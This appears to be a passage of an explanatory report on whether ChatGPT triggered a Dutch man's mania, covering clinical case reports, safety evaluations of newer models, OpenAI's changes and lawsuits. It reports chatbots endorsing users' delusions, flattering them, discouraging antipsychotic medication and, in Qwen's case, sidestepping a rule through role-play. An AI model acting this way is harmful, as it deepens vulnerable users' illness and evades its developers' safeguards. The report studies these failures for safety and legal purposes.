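The timing in Biesma's account supports the view that ChatGPT caused his illness. He describes using it in ordinary ways at first, then becoming attached to Eva, then developing the app and ending up in hospital. Mania usually builds over days or weeks, but his attachment to Eva grew over about half a year. If the mania began only when he gave up his work and hired developers, his earlier attachment can't have been a symptom of it.

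But his mood may have been mildly elevated for much longer than he realised. Before the "almost magical" night, he had already made pictures, videos and songs about his heroine. That could be an author having fun with new tools, or the start of an elevated mood. Knowing how much effort he put into promoting his earlier books would help to distinguish the two.

His late nights fit all four explanations, since AFP doesn't report how he felt the next day. They also suggest how a chatbot could make someone ill without endorsing any false belief. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) proposed that chatbots may drive mania directly by reinforcing high spirits, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging sexual impulses and keeping people awake.

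Østergaard tested this by pretending to ChatGPT that he was at least mildly manic. It praised his energy, kept up as he jumped between subjects, and drafted a flirtatious text message to a waitress. It also wrote a pitch for his imaginary company, which would sell a cryptocurrency whose value followed the planets. He admits that he set out to prove a point and may have steered the chatbot toward these replies. The test shows that ChatGPT would play along with a manic user, but it doesn't show that this causes mania.

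The content of Biesma's beliefs is limited evidence of what caused them. ChatGPT wrote the sentence about a "spark-like consciousness", so it contributed to that content. But a delusion can take its content from something that didn't cause it. Matthews's air loom drew on the science of its day, and someone who became manic while writing a novel about a submarine might have had delusions about submarines.

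His app is more informative. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes spirals that resemble mania and centre on a project the user develops with the chatbot. The user's mood is expansive, and eating, sleep and relationships suffer, but there may be no clear delusion. This sounds a lot like Biesma, with his app and two developers. If his chatbot use had been only a symptom, we might also expect grand plans or reckless spending unrelated to Eva. AFP reports none, although an article about chatbots could easily have left them out.

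The explanation that ChatGPT triggered or worsened an illness therefore fits slightly better than the other two. The evidence that his ChatGPT use was more than a symptom comes mostly from Biesma's own timeline, and doctors have rarely documented a chatbot causing a wholly new illness. His bipolar diagnosis complicates both arguments.

### Bipolar disorder at about 49

Biesma's diagnosis and his view that ChatGPT made him ill can both be right. A doctor can diagnose bipolar I disorder after a single manic episode, which the American diagnostic manual normally requires to last at least a week. *Bringing Attention to a Forgotten Age Group* notes that the patient doesn't need to have ever been depressed. *A Case of Lung Cancer with Brain Metastasis following Late-Onset Bipolar Disorder* explains that the manual rules out the diagnosis if a drug or a physical illness produced the mania. A chatbot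 is neither, so the correct diagnosis could still be bipolar I if conversations with ChatGPT had brought on a full manic episode.

Chatbots also seem to have worsened psychosis in other people with bipolar disorder. In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues found that seven of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a main diagnosis of bipolar disorder with psychotic features, as many as had schizophrenia.

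Biesma doubts the diagnosis because of his age. He was about 49 when he became ill, which is unusual, but how unusual depends on the study. *Incidence and characteristics of bipolar disorder in middle-aged adults* calls the research on this "highly inconsistent". One review it cites found that the illness most often begins between 15 and 19. A recent analysis of 192 studies put the median at 33, and Danish register data gave an average of just over 40. Data from Dutch general practitioners showed two peaks, one in youth and one later.

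Much of the disagreement arises because studies include different patients and define onset differently. The same illness may include a first depression in the teens and a first hospital stay at 40. There may also be several typical ages of onset. Bolton, Warner and colleagues (2020), in *Bipolar disorder*, reviewed 21 studies with 22,981 patients, and 14 found three separate clusters of onset ages.

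*Clinical correlates of age at onset distribution in bipolar disorder* allows a rough estimate of how often bipolar I begins after 49. Its 224 patients fell ill at an average age of 26.7. Their ages at onset fit best as two overlapping groups, with two thirds of patients in a group centred on about 23 and the other third in a more widely spread group centred on about 35. If the later group follows a bell curve, about 8 per cent of it, or 3 per cent of all patients, would have fallen ill after 49. The true share is probably higher, because many patients were younger than 49 when the researchers interviewed them. *Late-onset Bipolar I Disorder* gives a comparable figure, with 10 per cent of diagnoses made at 50 or later.

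Biesma's age is a reason to look harder at the diagnosis, but not to reject it. His doctors had to explain why he was ill at 49, and the alternative diagnoses are also uncommon at that age. *Treatment of bipolar disorders in older adults* distinguishes people whose illness begins after 50 from people who have their first mania after 50, following years of what looked like ordinary depression. Biesma could be closer to the second group. If he had been depressed for a winter at 25, for example, and never saw a doctor about it, he might not think of it as mental illness.

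The strongest argument for his doubt is that a first mania at an unusual age is more likely to have an unusual contributing cause. For this reason, doctors look for physical causes when someone has a first mania late in life. *Late-Onset Bipolar Disorder* mentions metabolic problems, infections and drugs as possible causes.

*Late-Onset Manic Episode* (Ltaief, Ben Mbarek and colleagues, 2026) adds multiple sclerosis, brain inflammation caused by the immune system, and frontotemporal dementia, which often changes behaviour before memory. It describes a 48-year-old Tunisian man with no personal or family psychiatric history who developed grandiose and persecutory delusions and spent heavily on unrealistic business ideas. A CT scan was normal, but an MRI scan showed a lesion in the right frontal part of his brain. Further tests suggested he did not have multiple sclerosis, and the doctors never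 established whether the lesion had made him manic. His delusions disappeared after three weeks of treatment with olanzapine, an antipsychotic.

The case report mentions no chatbot but is otherwise strikingly close to Biesma's story. It shows that a first episode of mania at this age can produce grand beliefs and ruinous business plans by itself, and that a normal CT scan isn't always enough. AFP does not report which tests Biesma's doctors did. If they did not do an MRI, he would have good reason to ask for one.

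### Two cases from clinical practice

Østergaard put clinicians' case reports first among the research he wanted, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Few exist so far, but these reports contain the medical history that news stories usually lack.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been manic or psychotic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder, and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

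She began using GPT-4o after a stretch on call that left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night giving the chatbot details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could not replace him and a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" as a real prospect. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy."

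Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and sure that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics, ending with cariprazine. She left after seven days, no longer delusional. Her diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and used it for therapy and for advice about a boy. The delusions about her brother returned three months after her first episode, when she had again slept little while travelling. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Cariprazine worked again, and she went home after three days.

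She relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but she had also lost sleep, gone back on a stimulant and stopped her antipsychotic, any of which could have contributed. The chatbot had also changed to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her first episode began within a day or two of her first using a chatbot, when she was already badly short of sleep, and she told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking". ChatGPT probably helped to turn her exhaustion and grief into a particular delusion, but her case is a poor example of a chatbot making a healthy person ill.

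The stronger example is from Denmark. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), by Østergaard and Klaus Munkholm, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then moved on to self-development and very personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians.

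He went into hospital voluntarily. The doctors found no drug use or physical illness. They gave him benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, against his will, and his mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Several of the rival explanations in the American case don't apply here, since he took no stimulant and had no known psychiatric history. He also seems to have recovered without an antipsychotic. Østergaard reasonably concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, with or without a chatbot, and many people with bipolar disorder have no close relative who has it. Finishing a thesis is also stressful and can cause a lot of lost sleep. Manic episodes can end without specific treatment, and the next one may be years away, so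 staying well for seven months doesn't rule out bipolar disorder.

Like the Danish man, Biesma had no known psychiatric history, and his illness developed slowly. However, a first mania is much less expected at 49 than at 25, so chance alone explains the timing of Biesma's illness less well. But a hidden physical illness is more likely at his age, and the Danish doctors at least reported looking for one.

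### Whether vulnerability explains the cases

UCSF Magazine's interview with Sarma, *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, answers "Probably not" in its subheading. Sarma says that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knows for sure. He helped write the report on the 26-year-old woman, so he accepts that such cases exist, but he doubts that the chatbot alone is enough to produce them.

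The known risk factors partly support Biesma's account. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists earlier signs of psychosis, unstable moods, isolation, insomnia and compulsive internet use. Some early cases involved amphetamine stimulants, recreational drugs or Parkinson's medicines that act on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The paper warns that the pattern could be misleading, because people with these risk factors may also spend more time online. The only match in Biesma's public story is his late nights. AFP reports nothing about his family history, medication or drug use, so its article can't rule out other risk factors.

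Vulnerability can also become an explanation that no case could contradict. If a man with no known risk factors becomes manic, a sceptic can reply that he must have had a hidden one. Doctors can test the claim only if they decide in advance what counts as vulnerability, such as an ill parent or an earlier mood episode, and then look for people without these risk factors, like the Danish patient.

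ChatGPT can still cause harm even if it harms only vulnerable people, just as peanuts cause allergic reactions only in people with an allergy. If Biesma had a risk of mania that hadn't surfaced in 49 years, and months of nights with Eva triggered it, then ChatGPT caused his episode in the ordinary sense of the word. Sarma's view counts against ChatGPT creating a wholly new illness, but not against it triggering an illness in a vulnerable person or worsening an existing one. Either would be enough to explain much of what members of the Human Line Project say happened to them.

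### Recovery after losing the chatbot

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a side effect, they often stop it and see whether the symptom fades. The same kind of test is harder to interpret when someone recovers from a spiral in hospital after losing access to the chatbot, because patients there usually also get medication, regular sleep and a break from whatever was going on at home.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, shows how hard it can be to separate a chatbot's role from other causes. Their patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected. His hospital care plan included "no ChatGPT", and over two weeks of treatment his sleep returned to normal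 and his grandiose ideas receded. The restriction continued at home, but he was mildly manic again when he later entered a private clinic. He then stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice and still got better.

His mood did not closely follow either the ban or the medication. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the event were the more likely cause, and that nobody can say how much ChatGPT contributed. But a chatbot can interfere with treatment even if it did not cause the illness. The transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department.

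That may have happened during Biesma's first hospital stay. He could still talk to Eva then, and he began to have doubts only during his second stay. But AFP does not report that he had lost access to Eva by the second stay, which was also much longer. Drugs for mania can take weeks to work, as they did for the Tunisian patient, so a short first stay might have failed even if the staff had taken away his phone.

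A clear recovery after losing access to the chatbot would suggest that it had been sustaining the delusion, but it could have done that without helping to start the illness. Allan Brooks's recovery is clearer evidence in one respect, because he gave up his beliefs without hospital treatment. But he may never have been psychotic, so his case is weak evidence about Biesma's.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

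Biesma's chat log would be the best starting point, because its timestamps could be compared with other records. If he sent one message at four in the morning and the next at seven, he slept for at most three hours between them. His phone might also show when he was moving around, and his bank statements and work emails might date the first unusual spending or missed deadline. If his sleep and spending changed before the long conversations began, that would suggest the conversations were a symptom of his illness or made it worse. If the changes came weeks afterwards, the conversations would be more likely to have triggered or caused it. His medical records would show what the doctors ruled out and when each treatment began.

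UCSF researchers are trying something like this with a larger group. According to UCSF Magazine, they are inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which the team will compare with what it knows about their mental health. López González reports that Stanford is taking part and that Sarma hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis. But the study recruits psychiatric patients, so it won't include the heavy users who stayed well.

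Researchers could compare people who talk to chatbots late at night with people of the same age who spend those hours on video games, and count how many in each group become manic. If the rates were the same, lost sleep would be a better explanation than anything the chatbot wrote. They would have to measure chatbot use before the first change in mood, because mania can make people talkative, which could itself increase their chatbot use.

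A hospital could also test the effect of chatbot access directly. All patients with mania who use chatbots heavily would get the usual treatment, and a random half would also agree to give up chatbots during their stay. This would show whether access delays recovery, a question Biesma's first stay leaves open, but not what made the patients ill.

Following patients for years would also provide evidence, though it would take the longest. Most people who have one manic episode eventually have another episode of mania or depression. If Biesma stayed away from chatbots and became manic again years later, it would be hard to deny that he had an underlying illness. Ten years of good health without medication would make his doubts about the diagnosis much more convincing. If he stays well while taking a mood stabiliser, nobody will know whether he needed it.

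## What have companies, courts and lawmakers done?

OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT to reply more carefully to people who may be psychotic or manic, and an independent test suggests that its newer models are safer than the one involved in most known cases. Private plaintiffs have filed more than 30 lawsuits against the company, and nine American states have also sued it, but no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's delusions. Biesma has few good legal options, because the European law that best fits his case covers only products released after 9 December 2026.

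### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI told AFP that it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and pointed to data showing 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its "desired behaviour" on mental health. OpenAI's account compares the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 with a later update, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much safer GPT-5 was than GPT-4o, the model most of the known cases involve, although AFP links the improvement to the release of GPT-5 in August.

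OpenAI estimated that bad replies fell by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide, and by 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. It based the estimates on real conversations and its own definition of a good reply, which outside clinicians had reviewed. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without access to those conversations. OpenAI also hasn't published the original rate of bad replies, so a 65 per cent cut could mean a fall from 20 in every 100 to seven, or from two in every 100 to fewer than one.

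A second comparison is more useful for judging cases like Biesma's because psychiatrists and psychologists rated the replies and GPT-4o was the baseline. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. In difficult conversations about conditions such as psychosis and mania, the updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The reduction was 42 per cent in conversations involving emotional reliance and 52 per cent in those about suicide. The clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of ratings, so a fair number of the replies were open to dispute. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and bad replies should be much rarer in everyday use.

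OpenAI also ran an automated test of replies to people in serious distress, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the August version. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it. The August version was less flattering, and users had complained that it was too cold, but cutting back on flattery evidently wasn't enough to make it respond well to someone losing touch with reality.

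ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions and can pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model. OpenAI has described an update meant to detect risk that builds gradually, which matters because a single message from a spiral can look harmless. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Biesma would have had to choose someone before his delusion began. If he had chosen his wife, he might well have removed her once he felt that she had betrayed him.

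### Tests of newer models

Brisson told AFP in May 2026 that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes, and that more people had recently spiralled while using Grok. xAI did not respond to AFP. Publicity also brings Brisson new cases, so a better way to check the models is to give them the same conversations and compare their replies.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. The logs came from the same collection as the earlier Stanford study of 19 users. The team selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long. After each user message, a newer model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. The researchers left that reply out of the conversation and moved on to the user's next real message. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored each reply for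 behaviour such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings or helping with self-harm.

| Who wrote the replies | Delusional | Relational, such as romantic | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

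The original replies are a poor baseline. The researchers picked these conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. That is one reason GPT-4o did so much better when retested. Another may be that the test left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, in which case it understates the danger to real users. The fairest comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 under the same conditions, where GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies was about two thirds lower. This is good independent support for OpenAI's claim that it improved its models, although OpenAI helped fund the research and one of its models did the scoring.

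Brisson's concern about Grok also looks justified. Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies more than four times as often as GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1 per cent of the time. Among Anthropic's models, the large Claude Opus 4.7 gave relational replies about twice as often as the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 against 13.6 per cent). Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, gave delusional replies only 32.3 per cent of the time. The results for these models may therefore not hold for their successors.

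Longer conversations remained a weakness. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. OpenAI reports over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations about suicide. The two results could both be right if they measure different things. OpenAI's published example involves users asking for instructions, which a model can refuse to give. GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in DelusionEval either, but it discouraged harm in only 63.2 per cent of the replies scored for that.

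Chatbots can also get around their safeguards through role-play. The Chinese model Qwen writes out its reasoning in readable text before it replies. In a conversation about AI sentience, Qwen wrote in this reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. Biesma began by asking ChatGPT to play a character from a novel, so a model that reasoned this way could have claimed, as Eva, to be conscious without technically breaking a rule.

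Moore and colleagues discard each test reply before the user's next message, so they can't show whether a better reply would have led anyone out of a delusion. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead uses a simulated user who deteriorates gradually and whose delusions include the AI itself. This is closer to Biesma's story, but a simulated user still can't recover from a delusion.

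### Warmth and challenge

A chatbot that contradicts its users may lose them. Millar went back to the older model when GPT-5 arrived. Many other users complained, so OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It did not remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. If Anna's lighthouse keeper told her that he was a computer program, she too might look for another chatbot that would play along.

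Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told AFP that companies might be tempted to make their chatbots more flattering because they are short of money and need to keep users. This is plausible, but companies also have financial reasons to avoid flattery. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for 16 hours a day pays the same monthly fee as one who uses it for ten minutes, but costs far more to serve. Lawsuits are expensive too. OpenAI did release a less flattering model knowing that some people loved the old one, though it quickly gave in when they objected.

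OpenAI says safety is "a core priority". It has changed its published rules so that ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming beliefs that may be part of a mental illness. It also now tests for emotional reliance before releasing a model. In one of its sample conversations, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT says it is there to add to the good things people provide, "not replace them". But it ends by asking why conversations with it feel easier, which invites the user to stay and talk about ChatGPT.

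In another sample, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no outside force can do this, suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to contact a professional or a friend. Under Brisson's LEAP method, a relative would express the same sympathy but not contradict the belief until the person asked for an opinion. A relative can wait because she can offer to drive him to a doctor the next day. A chatbot can't do that, and if it doesn't dispute the belief, he may think it agrees. OpenAI's ratings of individual replies can't show which approach works better for a chatbot. That would require trials with real patients.

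### Brooks's lawsuit and the cases like it

Allan Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists his suit with six others filed that day, some by families of people who died by suicide. According to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by his lawyers, he claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn him of the danger and broke California's unfair competition law. The alleged defects include flattering him, mirroring his emotions, and asking follow-up questions that prolonged the conversation.

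His lawyers argue that he used earlier versions without trouble and that things changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But that release came in May 2024, a year before his three-week spiral, which weakens the argument. His lawyers may need to show that a later change to the model or its memory made the difference, and OpenAI's internal records could help with that.

Brooks's strict product liability claim depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. For that claim, he would have to prove that a defect harmed him, but not that OpenAI had been careless. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Brooks has also claimed negligence, so losing this argument would not end his case, but it would make the case harder to win.

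A federal judge in Florida faced a similar question in May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning, and a California judge doesn't have to follow it. The distinction would help Brooks if he can show that his problem was a design that kept agreeing with him, but less so if the court sees only false statements about mathematics.

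OpenAI will probably also dispute causation, as it did in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The second argument is weaker against Brooks, whose lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on all the cases because the first filings often leave out important circumstances. That caution is reasonable because a complaint contains only one side's allegations, but it applies equally to OpenAI's summary of Raine's chats.

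Brooks's case is still far from a verdict. On 3 February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated it with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge settle the questions the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal counted 33 on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

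Some of the newer plaintiffs resemble people in the medical literature. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits in October for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, much like the young woman who used GPT-4o to look for her dead brother.

The plaintiff whose situation is most like Biesma's may be a Californian with bipolar disorder. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his claim that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He needs to prove that ChatGPT made an episode worse and that this led to his injuries, but not that it gave him bipolar disorder. His case could therefore test the kind of causation most plausible for Biesma.

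A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and doesn't suggest that the judge thought ChatGPT was to blame.

### American states and new laws

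In a non-binding letter in December 2025, 42 American attorneys general demanded that OpenAI and other AI companies adopt safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". They wanted independent audits of the models and a way to notify users who had received harmful replies. Such a notice could alert users that they were in a delusional spiral, as news stories about Brooks did for some members of Brisson's group.

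The two best-known American laws on chatbot companions predate the letter. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Neither law was written to address delusions. On a five-hour night with Eva, Biesma would have heard New York's reminder twice. It might have helped in the early weeks, but it would not have contradicted the idea that a machine had become conscious.

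Several states have since sued OpenAI under older laws against deceiving consumers. Florida did so in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They put particular emphasis on children, but they also accuse the company of encouraging paranoia and delusions. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

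These suits may be easier to win than Brooks's. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company claimed and knew, without having to show how one man became ill. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs includes public humiliation among the harms it attributes to ChatGPT, which is close to what happened to Brooks after he warned the authorities about his discovery. But a win for the states wouldn't necessarily bring him any money, and it wouldn't establish that ChatGPT can cause psychosis.

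### What a Dutch user can do

Millar told AFP that the European Union has been more assertive than the United States or Canada in regulating big technology companies. This has so far been of little practical use to someone harmed in the Netherlands in 2025.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, so it covers most of Biesma's months with Eva. Giving up his work and hiring two developers could count as decisions he would not otherwise have made. Proving that OpenAI used a forbidden technique would be harder. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and OpenAI could argue that the flattery was an accidental result of training on users' ratings. The preamble helps Biesma a little, because it states that a company need not have intended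 the harm. But regulators could not impose fines under the ban until August 2025, and a fine would not compensate Biesma.

The revised Product Liability Directive would suit Biesma much better. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health and resulting financial losses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. But the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't cover the ChatGPT he used.

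A person harmed by a model released in 2027 could rely on the directive, but OpenAI could still argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. For the same reason, a reader can't use these rules to sue over the content of an e-book. The claimant would have to argue that the defect lay in the software's tendency to flatter users or claim consciousness, much as Brooks may have to do in California.

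Biesma would have to rely on the older product rules, which cover movable goods and may not cover software. The EU's Court of Justice made such claims harder in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A reader had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because inaccurate advice is a service. OpenAI would almost certainly cite that judgment.

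Ordinary Dutch negligence law is probably Biesma's best route in Europe. He would have to prove that OpenAI acted carelessly or broke a legal duty, which could include the AI Act's ban, and that this caused his losses. He would normally have five years to sue from when he knew about the harm and who was responsible. Being vulnerable to bipolar disorder would not rule out a claim, because Dutch courts generally hold wrongdoers responsible even when the victim was unusually fragile. But they can award less if the illness would probably have appeared anyway, so the dispute over his diagnosis could decide how much he received.

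He could also try to sue in California, as Brooks did from Canada and a Lebanese father did after his son's death. Personal injury claims there usually have a two-year time limit, so his deadline could fall in 2027, although the rules allow more time for some people who were too ill to act. OpenAI could ask the court to send a Dutch case back to Europe.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in February 2025 that many chatbot apps for friendship and mental health were unreliable and sometimes harmful. Biesma was already talking to Eva by then, and the warning covered apps sold as companions or therapists, while OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant. The authority also enforces European privacy law, which entitles Biesma to a copy of the personal data OpenAI holds about him. The copy should include his surviving chats, and possibly any record of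 OpenAI's systems flagging them. OpenAI would normally have a month to respond and usually could not charge him. Requesting the copy is a sensible first step because any claim would depend on what he and ChatGPT wrote.
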